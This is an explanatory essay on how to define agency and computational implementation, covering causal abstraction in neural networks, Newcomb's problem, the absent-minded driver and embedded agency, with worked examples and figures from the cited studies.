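First, we have to choose where to draw the system's boundary. In the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, we can draw it with the stick inside or outside. Next, we need a list of causal variables to say where an action began. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, we could call the fall the wall's action, but the energy came from elsewhere. We also need a rule for which goals count, because behaviour alone never determines a reward function. We could even say that a broken thermostat that always gives the same output has the goal of giving that output.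 Finally, we need a standard for adaptation because, as the engineer Lotfi Zadeh remarked in 1963, every system is adaptive with respect to something.

For the claim that the boundary matters, they rely on Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*. A program that plays video games often shrinks the screen image before choosing a move. We can count the shrinking as part of the program or as part of the world it plays in. Jiang gives an abstract example in which a choice like this changes the best policy. We can turn it into a game for a robot:

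1. The robot can leave a coin fair or weight it so that it lands heads up to 90% of the time.
2. The coin lands, and the robot's camera takes a sharp picture of it.
3. A filter blurs the picture so much that heads and tails look the same.
4. The robot bets on heads or tails and wins £1 if it is right.

If the filter belongs to the environment, the agent receives only blurred pictures. Its best policy is to weight the coin as far as possible and bet on heads, which wins 90p on average. If the filter belongs to the agent, the environment supplies sharp pictures. The best policy is then to look at the coin and bet on the side that is up. This always wins £1, so there is no reason to weight the coin. The actual robot can't follow this policy, and watching an expert follow it would teach the robot nothing useful about weighting coins.

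Moving the boundary changes the standard by which we judge the robot, but not what the robot does or earns. If it always weights the coin fully and bets on heads, it wins 90p on average wherever we draw the boundary. That is the best possible result if the filter is outside the boundary, but 10p short of the best if the filter is inside.

### Whether agency is like velocity

A passenger walking forwards at 1 metre per second on a train travelling at 30 moves at 31 metres per second relative to the track. Velocity depends on a frame of reference, but nobody concludes that it is only a way of talking. Once we choose the track or the train as the frame, the passenger's speed is a fact. We can convert between the two speeds by adding or subtracting the train's speed, and some facts, such as how fast the passenger is approaching the carriage door, are the same in both frames.

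Jiang's boundary is rather like a frame in physics, since we can say exactly what changes when we move it and what stays the same. The other choices are less like one. A standard for adaptation seems closer to a definition. Whether a hill counts as a mountain depends on the height limit we set, but the hill's height doesn't, and we learn nothing surprising about hills by setting the limit. Even moving the boundary can amount to choosing a different thing to describe. A person with a stick weighs more than the same person without it because we are weighing two different things. Abel and colleagues anticipate this last point and reply that their argument doesn't rest on the boundary alone.

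The step from "we have to choose" to "the choice is arbitrary" is the weakest part of the argument. Some choices may be better than others, and Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that we might select frames by how well they help us predict or explain. Every sensible frame may also agree about some systems. If they all counted the mouse as an agent and none counted a stone, this difference would be the same in every frame, like the passenger's approach to the door.

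We can't check whether this is true, because Abel and colleagues give a purely philosophical argument and don't define which frames are allowed. Without limits, we could choose a frame in which every goal qualifies and every change in a system's output counts as adaptation. If rolling also counted as an action, a stone rolling down a hill would be an agent in that frame.

Barandiaran and colleagues' regress is less of a threat to this view than it looks, because a frame doesn't have to be an observer. The passenger would be moving at 31 metres per second relative to the track even if nobody were standing beside it. Similarly, a system could meet the conditions for agency relative to a certain boundary and certain variables before anyone described it that way. The regress would refute only the view that an observer's decision makes something an agent.

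Researchers have since written such choices into their definitions. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines an agent relative to stated choices about what counts as outside the system, which coarse states count as objects, how far ahead to look, and what the system does to maintain itself. It denies that this makes agency an arbitrary effect of the observer, because the choices specify what we are describing. It compares systems only under matching choices.

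*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) starts with two interacting parts chosen by the experimenter, without assuming that either is an agent. The experimenter intervenes on the system at random and measures the response. Agency depends on features of the influence between the parts, such as how lopsided, lasting and selective it is. The boundary, scale and time span are part of the experiment's description, just as the track is part of the description of a train's speed. Two experimenters who make the same choices should get the same answer. If they draw the boundary differently, they need a rule like the one for trains to tell whether their results conflict.

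## A neural network and the algorithm it is said to run

Testing whether a mouse has goals takes many trials, and most of what happens inside the mouse stays hidden. In an artificial neural network, experimenters can record every internal number and change any of them. The network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons, and each neuron combines the previous layer's outputs according to a set of weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives good answers. Nobody writes down the steps it follows, so researchers try to work out afterwards which algorithm it runs.

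One popular standard is causal abstraction, by which a network implements an algorithm if we can map the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables so that changing a state has the effect specified by the algorithm. This standard requires the counterfactual behavior that Putnam's rock lacked.

### Swapping part of a computation

Psychologists have tested people and animals with a puzzle about two pairs of objects. The question is whether the pairs are alike in being equal or unequal. Two circles and two squares are alike, because each pair matches. A circle with a square and a star with a moon are also alike, because neither pair matches. One algorithm for the puzzle has three steps:

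1. Check whether the first two objects are the same, and call the result *L*.
2. Check whether the last two are the same, and call the result *R*.
3. Answer "alike" if *L* and *R* agree, and "unlike" otherwise.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, by Geiger, Harding and Icard, describes a hand-built network that implements this algorithm. In a simplified version, a circle is 1, a square is 0, and the four objects are *x*₁ to *x*₄. The first neuron takes the value *x*₁ − *x*₂, or 0 if that is negative, and the second does the same with *x*₂ − *x*₁, so both are 0 when the first pair matches. The third and fourth neurons do the same for *x*₃ and *x*₄. The network outputs "alike" if the first two neurons have the same total as the last two. We map *L* to the first two neurons and *R* to the last two.

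To test the mapping, we run the network on one input, the base, and replace some of its neurons' values with those from another input, the source:

| Input | Neurons | *L* | *R* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: circle, circle; circle, square | 0, 0, 1, 0 | same | different | unlike |
| Source: circle, square; square, square | 1, 0, 0, 0 | different | same | unlike |
| Base with the source's first two neurons | 1, 0, 1, 0 | different | different | alike |

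The network answers "unlike" to both inputs, but the swap makes it answer "alike", as the algorithm predicts. Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention. The mapping's interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Here it is 100%, while guessing between two equally common answers would score about 50%. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) takes a high score to mean that a network faithfully implements the proposed algorithm.

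A score of 98% is harder to interpret. The network may run the algorithm and occasionally get a pair wrong, or it may run, without error, a slightly different algorithm that includes those exceptions. The same question came up with Omar's cigarettes, which we could count as lapses or build into his goals. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that unless we sometimes prefer the neater algorithm to the one that fits better, a network cannot misrepresent a pair as matching.

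### Recoding the neurons

Trained networks are seldom as tidy as the hand-built one. In earlier work, Geiger and others trained a network on the equality puzzle and could not find separate groups of neurons for *L* and *R*, but they found both variables after rotating the axes along which they measured the neurons' activity.

Suppose the sum of two neurons' values carries *L* and the difference carries *R*. Neither neuron carries either variable alone, so swapping one neuron would disturb both variables. To swap only *L*, we can convert the two values into a sum and a difference, replace the sum with the source's, and convert back. If the base values are 3 and 5, the sum is 8 and the difference, second minus first, is 2. If the source's sum is 4, the swap changes the sum to 4 and leaves the difference at 2, so the neurons become 1 and 3. Apart from scale, this conversion rotates the axes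 by 45 degrees. In practice, a computer searches for the rotation that gives the highest interchange-intervention accuracy.

A rotation is a linear map, so each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require recodings to be linear. Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation relative to whichever class of reversible recodings we permit, so we need to consider what happens if we permit them all.

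### A map for every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if every reversible recoding of each layer is permitted, any network implements any algorithm, under five assumptions:

1. We could list the possible inputs one by one, as we could list all strings of text.
2. Different inputs never put a layer into the same state, so every layer preserves all the information in the input.
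3. For each layer and each possible answer, some state of that layer would make the network give that answer.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to assign one to each of the algorithm's variables and leave a spare in every layer.
5. The network and the algorithm give the same answers to all inputs.

The last assumption limits "any algorithm" to those that match the network's behaviour, but we could reject other algorithms without looking inside the network. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost certainly satisfy the second assumption before training, if their weights are random and their numbers have unlimited precision.

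The proof is easiest to follow for a single layer of a network that solves the equality puzzle:

1. Number the possible inputs. Recode the layer so that each coordinate by itself identifies the input. Input 3 might become (3, 3, 3) and input 8 might become (8, 8, 8). The first coordinate stands for *L*, the second for *R*, and the third is spare.
2. Label the coordinates using the algorithm. If the first pair matches in input 3, then a 3 in the first coordinate means that *L* is "same".
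3. Swap the first coordinate of input 3 for that of input 8, which gives (8, 3, 3). No input produces this combination, so we are still free to choose which state of the neurons it stands for.
4. Work out what the algorithm would answer with *L* from input 8 and *R* from input 3. If the answer is "alike", let (8, 3, 3) stand for an unused state that makes the rest of the network answer "alike".
5. Do the same for every other combination. There are always enough unused states, because the combinations can be listed one by one, whereas the states that lead to a given answer are too numerous to list.

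The full proof repeats this from layer to layer and covers several swaps at once. The construction resembles Chalmers's input memory, since each coordinate records the whole input and we read *L* off the record by labelling it. Chalmers's requirement of separate regions made such records impossibly long, but here a single real number can encode any record. The coordinates also aren't separate regions, because changing one can change every neuron in the layer. Researchers had a good reason to drop Chalmers's requirement, since trained networks spread information across neurons, but that requirement had ruled out the input memory.

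The map in the proof also performs the algorithm's computation. We have to run the algorithm ourselves to carry out step 4, just as anyone writing the waterfall's translator would have to work out the chess moves. So if maps are unrestricted, we learn nothing about the network from a perfect score beyond the answers it gives.

### Trained and untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues tried to learn maps from examples, because a proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. They compared maps that use the neurons as they are, rotations, and non-linear maps, which were small reversible neural networks.

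For the equality puzzle, each object was a list of four numbers, and the network had three layers of 16 neurons. After training, it solved the puzzle more than 99% of the time. The researchers fitted each map on 1.28 million swaps and tested it on 10,000 others. When the maps were rotations, the three-step algorithm fitted the early layers well and the third layer much worse, which suggests that the network had stopped keeping *L* and *R* in an accessible form by that layer. When the maps were non-linear, the algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the evidence for that change disappeared.

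They then tried networks with random weights, which had not learned the puzzle. The most complex maps still reached more than 80%, so the maps must have supplied much of the computation. The theorem doesn't apply to these networks because they violate the fifth assumption.

Every kind of map scored about 50% for one algorithm, which copies the first object and then works out the answer from the copy and the other three objects. A perfect map for this algorithm should exist. A non-linear map fitted on only 1,000 swaps scored over 99% on those same swaps, but one fitted on the full 1.28 million stayed below about 55% even on the swaps used to fit it. The non-linear map was probably too small to be as intricate as the one in the proof.

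The most telling experiment used networks whose algorithm the researchers had chosen. If *p*, *q* and *r* stand for whether three pairs match, then "(*p* and *q*) or (*q* and *r*)" always has the same answer as "*q* and (*p* or *r*)". Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold the first formula's intermediate results in its second layer, and another to hold the second formula's intermediate results there. When they used rotations on that layer, the formula each network was trained on scored about 100%, while the other formula scored about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. When they used non-linear maps, both formulas scored nearly perfectly in both networks, so the scores no longer showed which formula each network had been trained on.

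Sutter and colleagues also tested language models from the Pythia family, which have 31 million to 410 million weights, tiny by 2026 standards. The task was to continue sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name, here Juana. The proposed algorithm checks whether the first or second person mentioned is giving, and names the other. With non-linear maps, the algorithm scored 100% in untrained models of every size. The two smallest models did not learn the task even after training.

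In the largest model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, even though the model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps. Maps with one or two layers became good enough later in training, and rotations came close to a perfect score only at the end, roughly in line with the model's own performance. This suggests that training reorganises the information so that a simpler map is enough to extract it. But when the researchers repeated the experiment on five other training runs of the same model, even the eight-layer map failed on one run that had learned the task, probably because they hadn't trained the map well enough.

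### Many explanations of one small network

Simple maps don't guarantee a single explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. The network had only two inner layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could search all its possible mappings.

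The researchers tested two algorithms, and both fitted the network perfectly. The two algorithms had 159 perfect mappings in total, not counting those that only narrowed another mapping. The researchers also worked in the other direction, first looking for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own and then interpreting the neurons in each part as logic gates. They found 85 such parts, with an average of about 536 interpretations each. These counts exclude interpretations that differ only by exchanging 0 and 1, so the ambiguity goes beyond the one between AND and OR in a single gate.

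Larger networks had more explanations. As the width of the inner layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but adding gates beyond four did not clearly reduce it further.

Sutter and colleagues proved a triviality result, on which every algorithm fits. Méloux and colleagues found underdetermination, where many candidates fail but too many pass to single one out. Their result is less damaging if, as Chalmers holds, one system can implement several computations at once. A network may well have two sets of neurons that do the same job in different ways. The explanations conflict only if each is supposed to describe the only way the network computes XOR.

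Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if we only want to predict and control the network. They doubt that simplicity can decide between them, since it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different explanation because it uses one more neuron. Later work has separated some of the questions involved. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that there can be more than one map between a given network and a given algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree exactly under interventions without our being able to infer from this where in the network each variable is.

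### Linear maps

The most common remedy is to allow only linear maps. A layer typically begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, so it can easily use any information that a weighted sum can extract. A linear map is therefore more likely to find variables that the network uses.

But networks don't have to store everything this way. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small networks to repeat sequences of symbols, and found that the networks stored each symbol as a direction and its place in the sequence as a size. No rotation separates the two. So when a linear map fails to find a variable, the network may still have it, stored differently. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for the carried digit in two versions of a language model that did addition. The best rotations produced the predicted answer in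 only one of 64 new cases for one version and eight of 64 for the other. The models may have no such variable, or the rotations may have missed it.

*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also succeed when they shouldn't, by connecting causally unrelated features into a pathway that imitates the variable the researcher was looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Plain rotations were too limited for some of the study's tasks, but more flexible linear maps made false pathways more likely. So restricting maps to linear ones excludes the theorem's construction but doesn't ensure that the variables we find are real.

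### Charging for complexity

We could penalize complex maps instead of banning them. This fits the Pythia results, in which the map had to be complex before training and could be simple afterwards. But it is hard to set the size of the penalty. If a rotation scores 90% and a two-layer map scores 99%, someone has to decide whether nine more points justify the extra layer, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to do so. Researchers had the same argument about probes, which are programs trained to read a variable off a network's activity, and never settled it.

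Millhouse's criterion seems to offer a way to limit the mapping's complexity, since it compares the length of the mapping with the length of the algorithm. It would exclude the mapping in the theorem, which contains the algorithm, but it may exclude too much. The algorithm for the equality puzzle takes three lines, while a rotation of 16 neurons generally takes 120 numbers to specify, so even the mapping used to find *L* and *R* in a trained network looks too long by this criterion.

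### New inputs

The map in the theorem is in effect a list of what to do with each combination of inputs, so it doesn't cover inputs that aren't on the list. This suggests testing maps on inputs unlike those used to find them. In the main language experiment, the test sentences were new but shared names with the sentences used to fit the map. When Sutter and colleagues tested with different names, even their complex map failed in the untrained model. In the trained model, it still scored 100%, and a rotation scored fairly well.

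This is the best evidence that any of the three remedies can distinguish a network that runs an algorithm from one that doesn't. But how well the test works depends on how new the inputs are. In the equality puzzle, the test objects were also new, but they came from the same random process as the others, and untrained networks still passed 80% of the time. The test also doesn't help much with XOR, which has only four possible inputs apart from noise.

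Geiger, Harding and Icard defend causal abstraction along these lines. They accept the theorem and are willing to say that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm the theorem covers, because we can use the map to control the network's answers by changing its states. But they deny that every such claim is explanatory.

They illustrate this with a circuit that solves the equality puzzle. One part checks whether the first pair matches, another works out the final answer directly from all four objects, and no part checks the second pair. But the two parts have the same value exactly when the second pair matches, so we can recode "the parts agree" as *R*, and the circuit then implements the three-step algorithm. Many people would feel that it doesn't really implement it, and Geiger, Harding and Icard trace this feeling to our expectations of a good explanation.

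Suppose a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces. If the child uses the three-step algorithm and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, we can predict that the child will solve it with arrows too. The prediction is reliable only if the child has a general way of comparing things that also works for arrows. A contrived map gives us no reason to think the child has one. There is some evidence that better maps support such predictions. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues, who used variables found with linear maps to predict how language models would handle variants of a task. One variant might ask whether a price in Turkish lira, rather than dollars, lies between two numbers.

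An algorithm may also describe a network well for only some inputs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) takes pairs of inputs, swaps the supposed variable in both directions, and groups together inputs for which the swaps work. The proposed algorithm doesn't yet explain the other inputs. This grouping is more informative than an average score, because a score of 80% could mean that the algorithm works perfectly for most inputs or imperfectly for all of them.

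We still have to decide which new inputs matter. A map that works for new names might fail for sentences in another language, and whether that counts against it depends on what we want to explain. Once we have chosen the inputs, though, whether the map works for them is a fact about the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right restrictions on maps to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

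That is a reasonable position about explanation, but it won't satisfy a functionalist who thinks that running the right program is enough for a mind. Whether a network has a mind can't depend on which of its answers we want to predict. If minimal implementation were enough, any two networks that met the theorem's assumptions and always gave the same answers would run the same programs, and so would have the same minds. Chalmers introduced separate parts to avoid this behaviourism.

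## Two decision problems whose answer depends on the model

Whether a network runs a given algorithm matters if we want to explain what the network does. It can also matter when you are making a choice that someone has predicted, perhaps by running the same procedure you are using to choose.

### Newcomb's problem

*Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick 1969) was the first published discussion of the following problem. Suppose Priya faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday a predictor studied her and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that she would take that box alone. The predictor is right about 99% of the people who take one box and 99% of those who take both.

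One way to compare Priya's options is to ask how much money she should expect after learning that she has taken each one. This is evidential decision theory:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Causal decision theory counts only what her act brings about. The predictor has already left, so nothing she does now can change what is in the opaque box. If *p* is the probability that it is full, the options are worth:

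- One box: *p* × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two boxes are better by $1,000 whatever *p* is.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that Priya instead treat her decision as the output of a procedure that the predictor has also run or accurately modelled. If the procedure's output is "one box", the predictor very probably got the same output and filled the box. Taking one box is then worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, as in the evidential calculation.

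Functional and evidential decision theory disagree about other cases, such as a hypothetical one in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both lung cancer and a love of smoking. An evidential reasoner avoids smoking because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. A functional reasoner who enjoys smoking smokes, because the lesion doesn't run anyone's decision procedure.

A 2020 survey cited in *Newcomb's problem* found that 39.0% of philosophers would take both boxes and 31.2% would take one. Both sides accept that people who take one box leave with far more money on average. Those who favour two boxes reply that the predictor rewards irrational people, each of whom could have had another $1,000. They can agree that Priya should sign a binding contract to take one box if someone offers it before the prediction, but they think she should be glad after the prediction if she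 never signed it.

### Where to change the model

Each calculation relies on a different model of the same events. The evidential model needs only the probabilities with which acts and contents occur together, with no arrows from causes to effects. In the causal model, arrows run from Priya's disposition to her act and to the prediction, which determines what is in the box. The act and the contents then determine her winnings. To evaluate taking one box, we cut the arrow from her disposition to her act, set the act to "one box", and leave the prediction alone. The functional model has arrows in much the same places, but they start from the output of her decision procedure, so changing that output changes both the act and the prediction.

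Two experiments would each support one of the models without settling which is right. In the first, we wait until the predictor has left, then pick half the participants at random and force their hands so that they take only the opaque box. This makes no difference to how often the box is full, as the causal model implies. In the second, we persuade a random half, before the predictor arrives, that taking one box is rational. Their boxes will mostly be full, as the functional model implies. A causal decision theorist would predict both of these physical results. The dispute is about which experiment we should think of when Priya asks what would happen if she chose differently.

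One might say that her choice comes too late to resemble the second experiment. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) attributes to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn the view that her decision existed before the prediction, and that thinking about it only reveals a view she already had. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and change their minds. This is true, but a predictor who is right 99% of the time must have foreseen most of these changes.

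Neal thinks the answer depends on how the predictor works. A predictor could do better than chance by using statistics about age or school grades, in which case Priya should take both boxes. But Neal argues that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating her thoughts. If functionalists are right about consciousness, the simulation is conscious too, and Priya can't tell whether she is the original or the simulation. Suppose the two are equally likely and she wants the original to get the money. Taking one box then has an even chance of causing the predictor to put in the million, so causal decision theory also recommends it.

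This makes a physical fact relevant, but only to someone who already accepts that causal effects are what matter. An evidential reasoner also takes one box when the predictor is statistical, if it is accurate enough. The argument about simulation also assumes functionalism, so it needs an account of when a machine implements a mind.

Functional decision theory depends on implementation more directly. The philosopher William MacAskill objects in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that there is no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator whose answers have a minus sign exactly when ours don't. It may be calculating the negative of each sum, or the same sum in a notation where the minus sign means "positive". He infers that whether Priya should take one box depends on how we read the predictor's symbols.

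The example resembles the gate that computes AND or OR, but I think it is a weaker objection than MacAskill suggests. On either reading, a fixed rule converts one calculator's display into the other's, so if we imagine a different sum, we have to imagine both displays changing. His other example is harder to answer. If implementation is as easy as Putnam thought, some process in the US economy might happen to match Priya's procedure. Imagining a different output would then mean imagining a different economy, even though the economy is plainly irrelevant to her choice. To exclude such matches, functional decision theorists need one of the restrictions that stop a rock from counting as running every program.

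They also need a way to work out what else would change if the procedure had a different output. If the procedure is a mathematical function, its output for given inputs is as fixed as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, so supposing a different output means supposing something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for this. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek counts this gap among the main challenges for their view. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks why Priya can't instead suppose something false but possible, such as that she is the kind of person who takes two boxes. That would avoid the impossibility, but we would still have to decide whether the prediction would change if she were a different kind of person.

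Another of MacAskill's cases shows a drawback of evaluating procedures instead of acts. You have to take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases has left a note saying that the bomb is there because you were predicted to take the right box. Functional decision theory tells you to take the left one, because agents who follow a procedure of doing so almost always find it empty and save $100. That may be a good reason to have had such a procedure, but it is hard to accept as a reason to take the left box when you can see the bomb in it.

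### The absent-minded driver

A similar problem can arise without a predictor. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. Home is at the second exit from the motorway and is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

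If he always continues he gets 1, and if he always exits he gets 0. He does better by leaving it to chance. Suppose he continues at each exit with probability *p*. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, and he reaches the motel if he continues twice, so his average payoff is

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

This is highest when *p* is 2/3, where it equals 4/3. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) explains that planning with a faulty memory always means maximising a polynomial, and this is a simple case.

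Now he reaches an exit and thinks again. In three trips under this plan, he would on average reach the first exit three times and the second exit twice, so he gives the first exit a probability of 3/5. Suppose he can choose a new value of *p*, for this exit and for any exit still to come. If he is at the first exit, his prospects are the same as they were in the bar. If he is at the second, he gets 4 for exiting and 1 for continuing, or 4 − 3*p* on average. His expected payoff is therefore

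3/5 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*p*).

Keeping *p* at 2/3 gives 1.6, but changing it to 1/3 gives 1.8. So he wants to abandon the plan, even though his preferences have not changed and he always knew he would reach an exit.

The driver would revise the new plan too. If he continues only a third of the time, he should assign a probability of 3/4 to being at the first exit, and with that belief the best *p* is 1/2. The only value he would never want to revise is 4/9. At that value, the probability of being at the first exit is 9/13, and with that belief the best *p* is again 4/9. But this policy averages only 32/27, or about 1.19 per trip, which is less than his original plan would have given him.

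Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. They argue that at an exit, the driver can decide only what to do there. He should therefore hold his behaviour at the other exit fixed. If he continues there with a probability of 2/3, his options now are worth:

- Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5
- Continue: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

The two are equal, so he has no reason to change his policy of continuing two times out of three. Any other value of *p* would make one option better. For example, if he always continued at the other exit, exiting here would be worth 2 and continuing only 1.

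In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein reply that it is odd for the driver to treat a change of mind as a single event. If he is at the first exit, he will soon face the same situation with the same powers of reasoning, so the same argument should persuade him again. Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, make the same objection to dividing him into two agents.

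Milano and Perea give another answer, to continue with a probability of about 0.53. In their model, the driver's belief about where he is changes with the policy he is considering. His expected payoff is then (8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*). This is the average payoff per exit reached, so a trip on which he reaches both exits counts twice. In defence of this answer, they prove that a driver whose beliefs don't follow their rule will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose him money. According to a comment on the programmer Wei Dai's post, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, the formula is right for bets that the driver settles at every exit, but he gets home only once per trip. That seems right, so someone could use the formula for betting but not for driving.

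| What the driver chooses | Chance of continuing | Average payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|
| A plan for the whole trip, in the bar | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| A policy for both exits, with his belief held fixed | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| A policy for both exits, with his belief changing to match | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| An act at this exit, with the other held fixed | 2/3 | 1.33 |

The last column seems to support 2/3, and Dai recommends working out the best plan again at each exit and following it. But this assumes that the driver should judge his choice by the average over whole trips, as he did in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein agree that following the best plan is the right rule for someone who can commit to it. They doubt that decision theory can determine what someone reconsidering at an exit controls, and think there are several reasonable ways to analyse the problem.

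Dividing the driver in two can also change the problem. Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, blames the paradox on a faulty model of the decision, and replaces the driver with two agents who are assigned to the two exits in random order. It is stable for both agents to continue with probability 2/3. But Piccione and Rubinstein note that it is also stable for one agent always to exit and the other always to continue. They then get home half the time, when the agent who exits comes second. Their average payoff is 2, which a single driver who can't tell the exits apart can't achieve.

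An ordinary causal graph doesn't show whether the driver makes one decision or two. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) finds that the graph can be the same whether one rule governs both choices or each choice has its own. The difference appears only when we add variables for the rules, as Kenton and colleagues did for the mouse on the ice. The driver presumably has one rule, because the same brain responds to the same view. If a surgeon changed that rule, the driver would behave differently at both exits. If a passenger grabbed the wheel at one exit, the driver's rule for the other would stay the same. As with Priya, we know how both experiments would turn out, but we still have to decide which one a change of mind resembles.

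### Acts that will never happen

If the world is deterministic, the state of Priya's brain and surroundings already determines which boxes she will take. She will perform only one of the two acts, and the other exists only in somebody's model. Neal reports that the philosopher J. L. Mackie thought it pointless to ask what someone in Newcomb's problem should do if their character determines what they will do.

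Compatibilists disagree, because they think freedom to choose is consistent with determinism. Neal requires only that Priya be free to reconsider in the ordinary sense, which doesn't imply that her choice is undetermined. Her thinking is one of the causes of what she does, so it isn't pointless even if its result is inevitable. On a traditional compatibilist account, her options are the acts she would do if she decided to. By this standard, taking the boxes to the moon isn't an option for her, but taking one box or both is.

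This gives Priya a list of options but doesn't specify what else would be true if she took each one. In a deterministic world, she could have decided differently only if the past had been different or something had broken the laws of nature. If we imagine a different past, the predictor may have seen different evidence, so the contents of the box may be different. If we imagine a tiny breach of the laws just before her decision, the contents stay the same. So a compatibilist can favour either answer to Newcomb's problem, depending on whether they imagine a different past or a breach of the laws.

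List, who argued that explanations of behaviour need agents, has a different compatibilist account. Physics may allow only one future for the exact state of Priya's brain. But many brain states fit the description "she has heard both arguments and is undecided", and some lead her to take one box while others lead her to take both. So both futures are possible at the level of description that psychology uses. The obvious objection is that she seems to have options only because this description omits the details that determine her choice. List can reply that if psychology is the right science for explaining choices, the possibilities at its level of description are the relevant ones. This reply works less well for a deterministic program, because a complete description of the program and its input allows only one output, even if it omits the hardware.

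Yudkowsky and Soares don't need alternative futures to be possible in this way. They regard the imagined result of each act as a tool for making decisions, not as a world that exists independently of the person imagining it. Likewise, a chess program can evaluate thirty legal moves even though its code determines which it will play, because the evaluation requires only a representation of each move, not a possible future in which the program plays it.

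### Agents inside their environment

Using such a representation is harder when the agent's model of the world includes the agent. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Alexei can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures and look for the input with the best result. Emmy's choice is itself a fact about her world, so she has no such function to put different acts into. She is also smaller than her environment, so she can't hold a complete model of it.

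AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal learning agent, is like Alexei. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, but no program could compute AIXI itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if an environment contains a second AIXI, no program could produce that environment. The first AIXI therefore doesn't consider it, and proofs that assume it does don't apply.

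Certainty about your own choice can make it impossible to evaluate the alternatives, even in a trivial decision. Suppose a program can take $5 or $10, and assigns probability 1 to taking the $5. To evaluate the other option, an evidential calculation needs the probability of each result given that the program takes the $10. Calculating this requires dividing by the probability that it takes the $10, which is zero.

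We could have the program look for proofs instead. Suppose it knows its own code, and searches for a proof of a statement that says how much it gets if it takes the $5 and how much if it takes the $10. If it finds a proof that the $5 is better, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Demski and Garrabrant show that with enough time to search, this program always takes the $5:

1. Let *P* be the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0."
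2. Suppose that *P* has a proof. The program finds it and takes the $5.
3. The first half of *P* is then true, because the program gets $5. The second half is also true, because logic counts an "if" statement as true when its condition is false, and the program doesn't take the $10.
4. So if *P* has a proof, *P* is true, and the program can prove this.
5. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, whenever we can prove that a proof of *P* would make *P* true, we can prove *P* itself. So *P* has a proof, and the program takes the $5.

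The program makes no logical mistake, but "if I take the $10, I get $0" is true only because the program doesn't take the $10, so the statement is useless for deciding whether to take it.

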